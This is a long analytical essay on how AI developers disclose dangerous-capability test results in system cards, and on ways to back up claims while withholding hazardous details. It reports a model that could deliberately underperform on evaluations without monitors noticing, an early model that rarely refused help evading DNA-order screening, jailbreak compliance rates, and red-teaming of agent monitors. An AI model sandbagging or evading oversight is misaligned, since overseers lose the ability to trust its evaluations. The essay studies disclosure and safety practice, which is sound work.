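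This is enough detail for a reader to argue with the result. A single critical failure is fatal, and even the best attempt had two, so the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 didn't give anyone a working protocol. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than the group with its successor. The earlier group had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but groups of ten also differ a good deal by chance. Nobody outside could have noticed any of this if the card had included only the statement that people using Mythos Preview "produced better protocols on average".

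The red-teaming results are also open to argument. More than a dozen experts tried to misuse Mythos Preview and rated how much it would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful signal for its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, and the median was exactly 2. The signal for the higher threshold, which concerns weapons worse than anything in the past, was a third of the experts giving a 4, and none did. Readers can see from these ratings why Anthropic was confident about the higher threshold but not the lower one.

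For cybersecurity, Anthropic compares the model with people less and describes what it did in more detail. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147 and five attempts at each to turn them into a working attack. Nearly every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. In all, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Anthropic also notes in the card that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain such an attack, so success isn't the same as breaking into a real user's computer.

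OpenAI was similarly concrete about Astra, reporting that the model built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. By contrast, Anthropic's biological section lists the kinds of mistakes the experts noticed, such as overcomplicated plans and too much confidence in speculative steps, but doesn't describe any of the plans.

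So the expected difference holds for examples but is reversed for measurement. The difference also doesn't apply to chemistry. The Mythos Preview card's chemical section is one paragraph. Two experts tested the model, and Anthropic reports only that their findings "mirror those of our biology red teamers". Readers can't tell whether Anthropic kept the section short as a precaution or because it did less testing.

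Publishing more detail doesn't always let readers judge a model's risk. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read the biological results for OpenAI's o1-preview and praised the company for publishing them, but couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. That definition was about helping people do harm, but the tests were multiple-choice questions.

### Why developers treat the two subjects differently

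Whether a fix was available explains well how much detail Anthropic gave in the cyber examples. Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws in version 148 before Anthropic described the test, so the description endangered only people who hadn't updated. Anthropic said much less about flaws that had no fix. According to Digital Watch, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement.

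A recent biological case suggests that whether somebody can fix a problem matters more than its subject. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, disclosed that an early version of the model with some safeguards turned off had rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Although the danger was biological, the safeguard was software that OpenAI could fix. OpenAI had already supplied an updated version that refused every such request, so attackers could no longer use the information.

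Defenders' needs also favor publishing more detail about cyber capabilities than about biological ones. xAI writes that it is "far more difficult to identify topics in cybersecurity that are purely offensive" than in biology or chemistry. Many thousands of people who maintain software can use a description of an attack, and nobody has a list of them all. The people who can act on a biological finding are mostly at health agencies, laboratories and DNA manufacturers, so a developer can reach many of them privately.

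Tests for pandemic risk also take more pages to explain than hacking tests, for a practical reason unrelated to secrecy. A developer can let a model attack a copy of a real browser and report that it got in, but it can't responsibly test whether a model helps someone cause a pandemic. It has to argue from substitutes such as exam questions, written protocols and expert ratings, and explain what each one measures. Some substitutes are elaborate. In one GPT-6.2 test that Turner quotes, OpenAI had the model try to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In another, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics.

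The last possible reason is commercial, since a description of a brilliant attack advertises a security product. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's current restricted model, invites security teams to apply for access and mentions that the company's own security service now runs on the model. But biological results can attract customers too. One of the most fully described biological tests in the Mythos Preview card came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The test compared the model with 57 people from the American job market in designing genetic sequences, and the model's average was in the top quarter. Anthropic presents this as an early warning, because designing sequences is a step towards many biological weapons, but a drug company could read it as a recommendation of the model.

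Commercial interest therefore doesn't separate the two subjects very well. It is still a reason to be careful with any result that is both frightening and impressive, because the developer would have had a motive to publish it even if nobody needed a warning.

### The reasons that developers give

Developers often leave out a test because it has become too easy. Anthropic "omitted CB evaluations that were already saturated by Claude Opus 4.5", meaning chemical and biological tests on which that model scored too high for the test to distinguish it from a better one. In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview solved each of 35 hacking puzzles in all ten attempts, and Anthropic said it was considering whether to keep reporting such puzzles. OpenAI dropped two older tests from the Astra card for the same reason.

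Leaving out saturated tests makes sense for researchers but serves other readers poorly. When a test of dangerous knowledge is saturated, the model passes it. If a developer omits those tests and keeps the ones the model still fails, the card looks more reassuring as the model gets more dangerous. Anthropic says the omitted biological tests had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments. It could still list each one as "passed", which would take about three lines and wouldn't help attackers.

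A third test is missing for a different reason. Anthropic says it found problems with the test's tasks and scoring. Disclosing this is useful because readers then know to treat the test's results in older cards with caution.

Precaution can also make a card vaguer. Anthropic writes that if it already has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, so the public learned of OpenAI's caution but not whether the model was that dangerous.

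Health officials can't tell from a cautious "treated as High" whether they need to prepare. If a model really could help a novice cause severe harm, they would want to know, because one company's safeguards cover only its own model and another developer might soon release something similar with weaker protection. The GPT-6.2 models are also High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

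Sometimes the reason for withholding detail is openly commercial, or close to it. Anthropic had to explain why its models had started improving faster with Mythos Preview. By its own index, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it drew the line between the two periods. If AI had caused the acceleration, the model might have been close to a threshold for automated research. Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused it. It called this finding its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more detail than it published.

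xAI had a reason for not testing something in the first place. It did not evaluate Grok 4's nuclear or radiological abilities, because governments restrict the relevant information and control the materials. That argument is plausible but incomplete. It gives a good reason to expect a low score, and a quick test would have confirmed it.

Some vagueness comes from the evidence itself rather than a decision to withhold details. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview couldn't replace the company's researchers, based mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. It admitted of this judgment that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", since the model did very well on every task precise enough to be a formal test. As models pass the tests that produce clear numbers, system cards will have to rely more on impressions, which will make the cards harder to check even if developers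 hide nothing.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after releasing the model. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". According to Transformer, some people argued that Google had kept this promise because it didn't require the report to come out at the same time as the model.

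The companies also decided which models their promises covered. Google called the early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Either description might be fair, but the promises cover very little if the companies can define these terms afterwards.

Other companies' system cards were also delayed. OpenAI rated its research tool Deep Research "medium" risk at launch and promised a card later. xAI's card for Grok 4 is marked as last updated on August 20, 2025, six weeks after the model went on sale.

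A system card can be published late and still be detailed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three reports from that spring, chosen because they were among the most detailed on biological and chemical tests. One was Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came too late to help anyone deciding in the first weeks whether to rely on the model, and too late for critics to influence the release.

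A missing card is worse than a vague one, because outsiders can't tell whether the company found something it didn't want to publish, found nothing, or never looked, so even a company that tested carefully gets no credit for it. State laws now require large developers to publish a summary with each new model, which should make missing cards rarer in the United States. But a summary can be much less informative than the report on Gemini.

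### Results before and after safeguards

A system card can report a model's dangerous abilities without reporting whether the model will use them for a stranger, or the reverse. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI looked at what developers had published about models up to early 2025. It wanted results from both before and after the developer added safeguards.

Only OpenAI's report on o1 gave a satisfactory account of what the model could do both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but did not publish results for the protected versions. Google published results only for the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Meta's and DeepSeek's omissions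 are more serious because anyone can download those models and remove the safeguards, so the result that matters is what the models can do without them.

FAR.AI demonstrated the problem with four models. It tested their knowledge with chemistry questions, then rewrote those questions as requests a weapon maker might send and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
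|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers who saw only the middle column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous. The last column alone would make o1 look like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker considerably more help. The figures are only a demonstration, because FAR.AI had no access to unprotected models and had to choose questions harmless enough for the ordinary versions to answer. A chemistry quiz is also a weak measure of the ability to make a weapon.

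Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly. xAI tested Grok 4's dangerous knowledge with its safeguards removed. It separately reported that the model with safeguards answered 1% or fewer of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But those requests covered all kinds of crime, and xAI gives no separate figure for biology. On a test of malicious tasks that require tools, Grok 4 still complied 14% of the time.

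SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why even these two sets of results may not be enough. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with all its safeguards, with the separate biological filters turned off, and with no biological safeguards at all. The fully protected version refused every screening-evasion request. A card with only that result would have been accurate and reassuring, but readers would not have learned that the filters provided nearly all the protection. The early model behind them rarely refused, so an attacker who got past the filters would have met almost no resistance.

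SecureBio received access on October 26, reported its first findings four days later and finished on November 13, four days before the release. It published its own summary on December 2. Because SecureBio tested the product before the release, it helped to change the product as well as inform the public. FAR.AI had recommended that government institutes get the same kind of access to unprotected models.

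### Signs of what an omission protects

The simplest way to judge an omission from a system card is to ask what an attacker could do with the missing item. The table applies this test to some of the omissions above.

| What is missing | Stated reason | Who would gain most from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found | Nobody has repaired them yet | Attackers |
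| How Anthropic's researchers sped up progress | "Research-sensitive" | Rival developers |
| Results of biological tests that older models had saturated | They no longer distinguish between models | Outside experts |
| Who tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability | None | Outside experts |
| Who tested Grok 4's hacking ability, and how | None | Outside experts, and possibly rivals |

Silence about the unpatched flaws clearly protects the public from attacks, but xAI's silence about Grok 4's testers does not. xAI relies on these testers to conclude that Grok 4's cyber abilities "remain below the level of a human professional", and uses that conclusion to justify having no special cyber filters. But it doesn't name the testers or give any of their results. A confidentiality agreement may be the reason, but xAI could have said so.

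The research advance is a harder case. Withholding it protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, but it might also protect the public if the advance would help less careful developers build dangerous models sooner. The company itself may not know which motive mattered more.

Some omissions are temporary. Anthropic promised to release the details of the flaws once they were patched. Omissions labelled "research-sensitive" have no such end point, but they are more credible than omissions nobody else has seen, because external reviewers received extra detail and could object.

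Disclosing bad news in a card is another encouraging sign. In the Astra card's overview, OpenAI said the model had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately in an evaluation, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. That is awkward to admit in a document full of evaluations, and a company that wanted only to look good would have left it out. The disclosure doesn't prove that OpenAI was candid about everything else, since a developer can admit to one problem and stay silent about a worse one.

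Comparing a company's successive system cards can reveal omissions that no single card shows. If a test disappears, readers should be able to find out why. OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card "to reduce confusion" and added examples in its place, according to its log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened their safety frameworks over time without clear justification. They pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless the company logs and explains its changes, and this applies to system cards too.

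A developer can also include information in a system card but make it hard to find. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong", and that he tries to skip those. Few people read even as much as he does. In the Astra card, the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71, according to OpenAI's contents list. In the card for GPT-6.2, two and a half months later, the biological results start on page 7. Moving them forward gave attackers no new information but made a busy official much more likely to see them.

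### What one sentence tells an attacker, a defender and a regulator

After outside testers tried Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, Anthropic wrote that the model could carry out "autonomous end-to-end cyber-attacks", at least against small, poorly defended firms. One of the simulations would have taken an expert more than ten hours.

Criminals already attack small, badly protected companies. A criminal who learns that an AI model can break into one without an operator gets a new idea, that one person could attack hundreds at once. Most criminals can't get Mythos Preview, but some will wonder whether a model they can get would be good enough.

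The manager of a 50-person company learns that not being worth an expert's time no longer keeps the firm safe. Anthropic adds that the simulated networks had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. This is useful, but any security adviser would have named the same problems, and the manager still doesn't know which one to fix first.

A regulator can tell roughly who is at risk. Small companies with weak security already are, but power stations seem to be a less immediate worry, because Anthropic reports in the same passage that the model failed in a simulated industrial environment. The regulator can't tell from the sentence how often the attacks work or how much they cost.

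Anthropic could have added one more sentence. These three are invented:

| Extra sentence | Attacker | Defender | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, at about $400 of computing per attempt." | Can work out whether an attack pays | Learns how urgent the problem is | Can estimate the scale and compare later models |
| "It failed every time the administrators' accounts required a second login step." | Learns to avoid such companies | Learns what to fix first | Can consider requiring the second step |
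| "It usually got in through one brand of remote-access software," with the brand's name | Gets a list of targets | Learns something only if the company uses that brand | Knows which manufacturer to call |

The second sentence is the best one to publish. The manager learns of a cheap, specific repair from it, while the criminal learns only to look for companies that haven't made that repair, which criminals already do. The third belongs in a private message to the manufacturer until there is a fix.

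The value of the first sentence depends on the cost it gives. At $400 per attempt and six successes in 20, each break-in costs about $1,330. An expert who charges $150 an hour would cost $1,500 for ten hours of work, so the model is hardly cheaper than a person and the sentence gives criminals little encouragement. If an attempt cost $40, a break-in would cost about $130, and the same sentence would encourage them much more. But the regulator most needs to know the cost when it is low. If a developer publishes the cost only when it is reassuringly high, readers will learn that a missing figure suggests a low one, and criminals can draw the same conclusion.

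## Ways to support a claim without publishing the dangerous details

A developer that withholds a method, a cost or a date can still give outsiders some reason to believe its claims. It can publish a code computed from a secret document, so that anyone who later sees the document can check that it hasn't been changed. It can also prove a narrow claim mathematically, let someone else examine the evidence, or publish everything except the dangerous parts.

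### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a short code, published while a document is still secret, that lets anyone check later whether the author changed the document. A hash function computes the code from the document's characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always turns "hello" into the same 64 characters, beginning 2cf24dba, but turns "Hello" into a completely different code, beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct an unpredictable document from its code, or to find two documents with the same code.

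Suppose the invented company whose model broke into building control systems finishes its report on March 1 and publishes only the report's hash code. In September, once the manufacturers have repaired their systems, it publishes the report. Anyone can then run the report through the same hash function. If the company has changed "14 of 20 attempts" to "4 of 20", the result won't match the code published in March.

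A matching code proves that the report existed by the day outsiders first saw the code. It doesn't prove that the report is true or complete, because the company could have invented the results in February or withheld a worse report. The company could also commit to both an alarming report and a reassuring one, then reveal whichever suits it. Outsiders can catch this only if they keep a list of every code and ask about the ones the company never explains.

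An attacker can also uncover a short document by guessing its contents. If the company commits to the name of one manufacturer and only 200 firms make such systems, an attacker can hash all 200 names in less than a second and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, then revealing the number along with the document. With 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 3 × 10^38 versions of each name. A commitment to the date on which Anthropic or OpenAI found its cryptographic weakness would need the same protection, since there are only a few hundred plausible dates.

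### Anthropic's hashes for unpatched flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used commitments when Anthropic announced the model in April. Nearly all the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the team could describe very few of them, and it acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists 15 codes for reports and working attacks on targets including browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software. Those 15 codes could not have confirmed the company's headline claim that it had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues also admit in a footnote that the files behind the codes "could be empty".

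Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The promise was hard to check because outsiders didn't know when Anthropic had reported each flaw and so couldn't work out each deadline.

In May Anthropic began publishing a much larger ledger. By November 2, it contained 7,349 codes, one for each finding that the company had reported or planned to report (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each code covers, including a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The list doesn't mention a random number, but this hardly matters when the document contains a long technical description, since nobody could guess that description word for word.

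The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its codes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the code or first listed it. To check when a code existed, an outsider needs an archived copy of the page. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first few months, so the date from an archived copy might be off by weeks.

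Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings its contractors had reviewed were real. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, which produces a new code, or when somebody else had already reported the flaw. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the code, the date and the word "withdrawn", so they can't tell a corrected typo from a false alarm. Anthropic could state the reason for each withdrawal without helping attackers.

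### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can convince others that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right every time. If she is right every time, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

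Researchers have applied this to software, where the secret is an input that makes a program misbehave. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, built a tool that turns the question of whether a secret attack triggers a flaw in a public program into a calculation. The person with the attack can then prove that it does, without revealing it. They used the tool to prove that old versions of three programs had serious flaws, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, showed that such proofs are practical even without source code.

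A proof of this kind could help a researcher if the software's maker has ignored their private report, because users would learn that the flaw is real and could demand a repair. Attackers would also learn which program has a flaw, and perhaps its type, so the proof removes the data hazard but leaves an attention hazard.

### Google's proof of a quantum attack

On March 31, 2026, Google's quantum researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to support their claim about an attack they had not published. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could break bitcoin's elliptic curve in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were almost 20 times higher. The researchers wanted to withhold their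 circuits, the exact sequences of operations, but worried that an estimate without evidence would seem intended to scare cryptocurrency owners.

The proof works as follows:

1. The researchers give a secret circuit to a public checking program.
2. The program hashes the circuit and generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents, which makes it very hard for the researchers to arrange easy tests.
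3. It simulates the circuit on every input, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and the Toffoli gates, the expensive operations that largely determine how long an attack takes.
4. Special software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and accepted the circuit.

The public receives the proof, the hash and upper limits on the circuit's size. If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130.

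The circuit performs only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The full attack repeats that step 28 times. In the version with the fewest qubits, each repetition needs at most 2.7 million gates, plus about 0.2 million for looking up values in tables. The total is about 81 million gates, which is consistent with the 90 million that Google announced. Experts could accept this arithmetic without seeing the circuit because it uses well-known methods.

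The proof does not cover the estimates of nine minutes and 500,000 physical qubits. Those estimates depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale, such as how quickly its control system reacts. Google therefore has not proved that bitcoin could be broken in nine minutes.

The proof also depended on the checking program, which had bugs. On April 17, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof that Google's original checker accepted, purportedly of a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates. The forger exploited one bug to hide Toffoli gates from the counter and another to use operations that a quantum computer can't perform. Nobody would believe a count of zero, but the forger could have chosen a more plausible number. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific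 claims.

Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in the type of proof software that Google used, all since patched. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) reports that the financial service Payy lost about $1.9 million in September to a forged withdrawal because the proof software beneath its own correct code had a bug. Publishing the checker is the best protection. Google did so, which allowed an outsider to find the bugs within weeks.

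### How long the secret lasted

Google's hidden circuits stayed ahead of published work for only two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates. An open competition then improved on both figures, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a version with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates.

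Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, now thinks the team should have published openly. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, because an earlier paper of theirs had already described the main trick. He gives three reasons to expect such secrets not to last in future. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals and spies learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He says Google's paper led directly to the open competition.

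This is unusually good evidence that showing something is possible helps others do it, because it comes from someone who had wanted to try the experiment. It is still hard to say how much of the two months was due to the announcement and how much to the earlier paper. Either way, the secrecy gained very little. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives 2029 as Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography, so a two-month delay covers a small part of the time defenders need. The proof did give defenders a credible estimate in March, but full publication would have done so too.

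A company can prove some attacks on encryption more simply by answering a challenge. An outsider generates a new pair of keys, publishes the public key and asks the company to work out the private one. Anyone can quickly check the answer, and it reveals nothing about the method. Anthropic and OpenAI could support their December claims this way if their attacks are cheap enough to carry out. But the challenge would have to name the type of encryption, which they and the government have refused to do.

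### Why a model's abilities are harder to prove

Google could prove its claim because a short program can check whether a circuit adds two points correctly, but no program can check whether a model would "substantially help" a novice make a weapon. A developer would have to prove something narrower, for example that a model with a certain hash solved 14 of 20 tasks. The proof wouldn't show that the tasks were realistic or that the developer hadn't trained the model on the answers. Nor could it show that a model lacks an ability, since any test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

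The size of the calculation is another obstacle. Google's proof covered a calculation of several billion steps. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, and an attempt to hack a network might take a million tokens. Researchers have developed more efficient proofs for this kind of arithmetic. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says the tools probably still need to become more efficient on large calculations. The developer would also have to prove how the target network responded to each of the model's actions.

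### Attestation

For most claims about a model, somebody outside the company has to look at the evidence. In an attestation, an outside party states that it has examined withheld evidence and reports what it concluded. The attestation's value depends on what the party saw, whom the party relies on, and whether it could have published unfavorable findings.

| | Government institute | Expert panel | Embedded assessors |
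|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | CIRG's review of Anthropic's lattice papers | METR's work inside Anthropic |
| Access | The model, sometimes for only a few days | Whatever the developer shows it | Internal systems, staff and documents, within an agreed scope |
| Independence | Needs no money from the developer, but its government may want to use the finding | Members have other jobs and reputations to protect | Depends on the developer for continued access |
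| Who controls publication | The institute and its government | The panel, apart from anything its members have promised to keep secret | The assessors, subject to redactions by the developer |

How much access an outside tester needs depends on the claim. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where a tester can only question the model and read its answers, from grey-box access to some of its inner workings and white-box access to all of them. Black-box access is enough to confirm that a model can break into a system, because the tester can watch it happen. A tester needs much more to report that a model can't break in, including time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

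Expert panels can judge a mathematical proof better than almost anyone, but they see only what the developer shows them. Members of CIRG serve in a personal capacity, so their employers aren't endorsing the group's conclusions. At least three of them also wrote or co-wrote papers described above: Dan Boneh (Google's paper), Eran Tromer (*Cheesecloth*), and Matthew Green (the study of proofs without source code). The field is so small that the people best able to review a secret result will often have produced similar results themselves or know those who did.

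Embedded assessors work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An attestation from the second visit is therefore weaker evidence than "employee-like access" suggests, so a report should describe what the assessors couldn't see.

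The companies made longer arrangements that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded evaluators let each publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the report comes out after the model's release.

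### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four possible levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment. The examples below apply them to the invented company.

| Level | What the public might read | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place | "An outside evaluator reviewed our tests in April." | Ask the evaluator what it found |
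| A summary report | "The evaluator agrees that the model can take control of building systems, but considers two of our tests unrealistic." | Compare the verdict with the company's own |
| A detailed report | The scope, evidence, uncertainties and unresolved recommendations, with dangerous details removed | Challenge the reasoning, and check later whether the company acted |

Stating only that a review took place may be worse than saying nothing, because readers tend to assume the evaluator approved. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and would say whether the removals affect its conclusions.

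The current embedded assessors don't focus on dangerous capabilities, so the public still relies mainly on government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio for evidence about them. A claim is considerably stronger if both a government institute and a private evaluator have confirmed it than if only one has, because they depend on different people for money and access.

### Redaction with stated reasons

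When a developer redacts a document, it publishes the original with some passages removed. A black bar alone tells readers only that something is missing. The invented company could put this in its place:

> We have removed two sentences that name a manufacturer whose systems are still unrepaired. The outside evaluator has read them and agrees that they do not affect the conclusion. We will restore them when the repair is available.

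A company that withholds dangerous details can say how much it left out, why, who has seen the missing text and when readers can expect it. Attackers learn little from this. Laws in California and New York already require something similar. The stated reason can be false, so the disclosure is most useful when someone outside the company has read the missing text.

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to let readers detect later changes to the missing text. It hashes each removed passage together with a different random number and prints the resulting hash beside the gap. When it restores a passage, it also publishes the random number, so readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the original. The random numbers are essential because a removed passage may be only a name, which an attacker could otherwise find by hashing likely names and comparing the results.

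### Aggregate figures

Totals and rates can support a claim without describing any single flaw. Schneier and Lie asked Anthropic for error rates in April, and the dashboard now provides some of that information. By November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

This is a strong result for the findings the firms reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. If only half of the other 31,590 were real, the overall rate would be 57%. The 94.2% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without the same check. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by having the firms review a few hundred of the remaining findings, chosen at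 random.

Anthropic's figure alone makes Claude's severity ratings look more settled than they are. Anthropic compared them with the outside firms' ratings and found exact agreement in 88% of cases. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic points out that some of the gap may arise because maintainers apply rules specific to their own projects, but the outside firms are also working for Anthropic.

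Published totals are more credible when the publisher sometimes corrects them downward. Anthropic corrected some of its totals in November. Three of them fell because the company had found duplicates and stopped counting some withdrawn findings, and it explained this on the dashboard.

### Timed release

In a timed release, the developer publicly promises to publish the details later. The publication date can depend on when the developer reports a flaw, as with Anthropic's 135-day period, or on when a fix appears. Trail of Bits describes waiting 30 days after a fix before full publication as current best practice, because it gives people time to install the fix.

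A fixed deadline for publishing flaws puts pressure on maintainers, but it can also expose their users. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629. If it published the rest on schedule, attackers would get working descriptions of many unrepaired flaws, but if it kept extending the deadline, its promise to publish would mean little. Waiting to report flaws to maintainers is also risky. Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had been finding the same flaws, and some of those people could have been attackers.

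Google set no date for releasing its circuits, reasoning that replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes far longer than fixing ordinary software. That may be right, but without a date or a condition for release, nobody can say that a developer has waited too long.

### Different versions for different readers

Anthropic's ledger also gives each group of readers a different amount of detail. Maintainers receive the full report on a flaw in their own software. The public first sees a code and a date, then the severity once the maintainer has been told, and finally the name of the software and the details. This limits how many people hold a dangerous document, but it also allows a developer to give each audience a different account. A developer could tell officials that a model is alarming and customers that it is manageable, and neither group could compare the two accounts.

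A shared commitment makes this harder. If the company gives officials, evaluators and the public the same code for its full report, anyone who holds the report can check that it is the one the company committed to. The public summary can still mislead, but an evaluator who has the full report can say so.

The developer should propose what to withhold from each group of readers, because it usually knows best what would help an attacker. But it also has the most to gain from hiding a failed test, so an outside evaluator who has read the whole document should approve the removals. Maintainers should have a say over details of unrepaired flaws in their software, but only until a deadline, since the flaws may embarrass them. Where officials insist on a removal for national security, the public version should attribute the decision to them.

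Commitments could also help with confidential reports to governments. Suppose the invented company had published the code for its March report on the day it sent the report to CISA, and CISA had signed a receipt for the same code. Nobody could have learned anything about building controls from the code. After the attacks on hospital heating in November, a legislator who obtained the report and the receipt could have proved that officials had received that exact warning eight months earlier. The company would have to publish codes on a fixed schedule, even in months when it had nothing to report, so that nobody could infer from a new code that it had sent a warning.
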